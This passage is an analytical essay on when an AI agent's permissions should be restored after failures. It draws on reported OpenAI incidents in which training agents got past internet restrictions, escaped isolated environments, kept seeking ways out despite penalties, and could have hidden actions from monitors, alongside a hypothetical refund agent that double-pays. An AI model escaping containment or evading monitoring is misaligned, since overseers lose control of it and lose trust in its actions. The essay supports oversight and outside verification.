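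On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot, although the company's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out more attacks on its own defences. It also said it would never resume training that model.

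Those conditions were clear, but they did not specify how many attacks the defences had to withstand. OpenAI's testing agents did escape their isolated environments and reach the internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its shutdown systems and resumed training on 1 October. It said the testers had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is some reassurance, but finding several new weaknesses is also a reason to suspect that others remain.

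OpenAI restarted training with narrower permissions. Models now learn to browse on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. The company will widen access when better safeguards "justify" it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report. A new version number should neither clear a bad record nor carry over a good one, so the case for trusting GPT-6.2 Astra depends on what OpenAI changed and how it tested the change.

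OpenAI's record on candour is mixed. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, the company kept quiet about a related incident while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. It has since published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains a procedure for disclosing such behaviour and six reports. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

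### Was the cause found?

A rule for restoring permissions should start with the cause of the failure, because a period without failures may only mean that the conditions that trigger them haven't recurred. Suppose the refund agent pays twice in 30% of cases where the payment service times out, and one refund in 1,000 involves a timeout. The shop would need about 10,000 refunds in normal operation without a double payment to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Nine simulated timeouts without a double payment would be about as strong evidence, because the unfixed agent would have only a 4% chance of passing them all.

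The shop should also vary the timeouts, in case the repair covers only the original version. OpenAI's incidents show that a first repair can miss the underlying cause. Closing a gap in a network stops one escape, but OpenAI's models had looked for ways out in several different settings. In September, the agent did so even though OpenAI was already penalising the behaviour in training.

### Does the old record still count, and where does the agent restart?

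The answers depend on both the fault and the repair.

| What went wrong at the shop | Repair | Old record | Where the agent restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It paid twice after timeouts | The payment system rejects duplicates | Mostly still counts | $50 limit, briefly |
| It misread the refund policy | The supplier retrains the model | Counts for little until new tests support it | Employees approve every refund |
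| The supplier hid complaints | New management at the supplier | Only what the shop checked itself | Drafts only, with the shop keeping the log |

The simplest repair is often the best way to keep the agent's past record relevant. Adding a rule to the payment system, for example, leaves the agent's other behaviour unchanged, while retraining can change all of it. The agent should restart at a stage where someone would catch the fault before it did harm. A $50 limit would not by itself stop duplicate $40 payments, so the duplicate check has to work before the agent restarts under that limit.

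An agent can regain permissions faster than it first earned them if much of its old record still counts. An airline pilot who has flown too little recently needs three supervised landings, not another 1,500 flight hours. But if the same fault returns after a repair, the organization deploying the agent should stop giving credit for the old record, because the organization's explanation of the failure was probably wrong.

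### Who outside the developer confirms it?

The developer knows the system best, but also gains most from restoring it. The FAA could inspect Boeing's aircraft itself before returning any authority to the company. OpenAI's restart in October had less outside confirmation. Three weeks later, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

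In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

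A company can't reasonably leave every small fault unrepaired until outsiders arrive. The refund shop could let its own engineers restore the agent's $50 limit, but have its finance department rerun the timeout tests and audit a sample of payments before restoring the $500 limit. The supplier should provide the logs but have no vote on restoring either limit.
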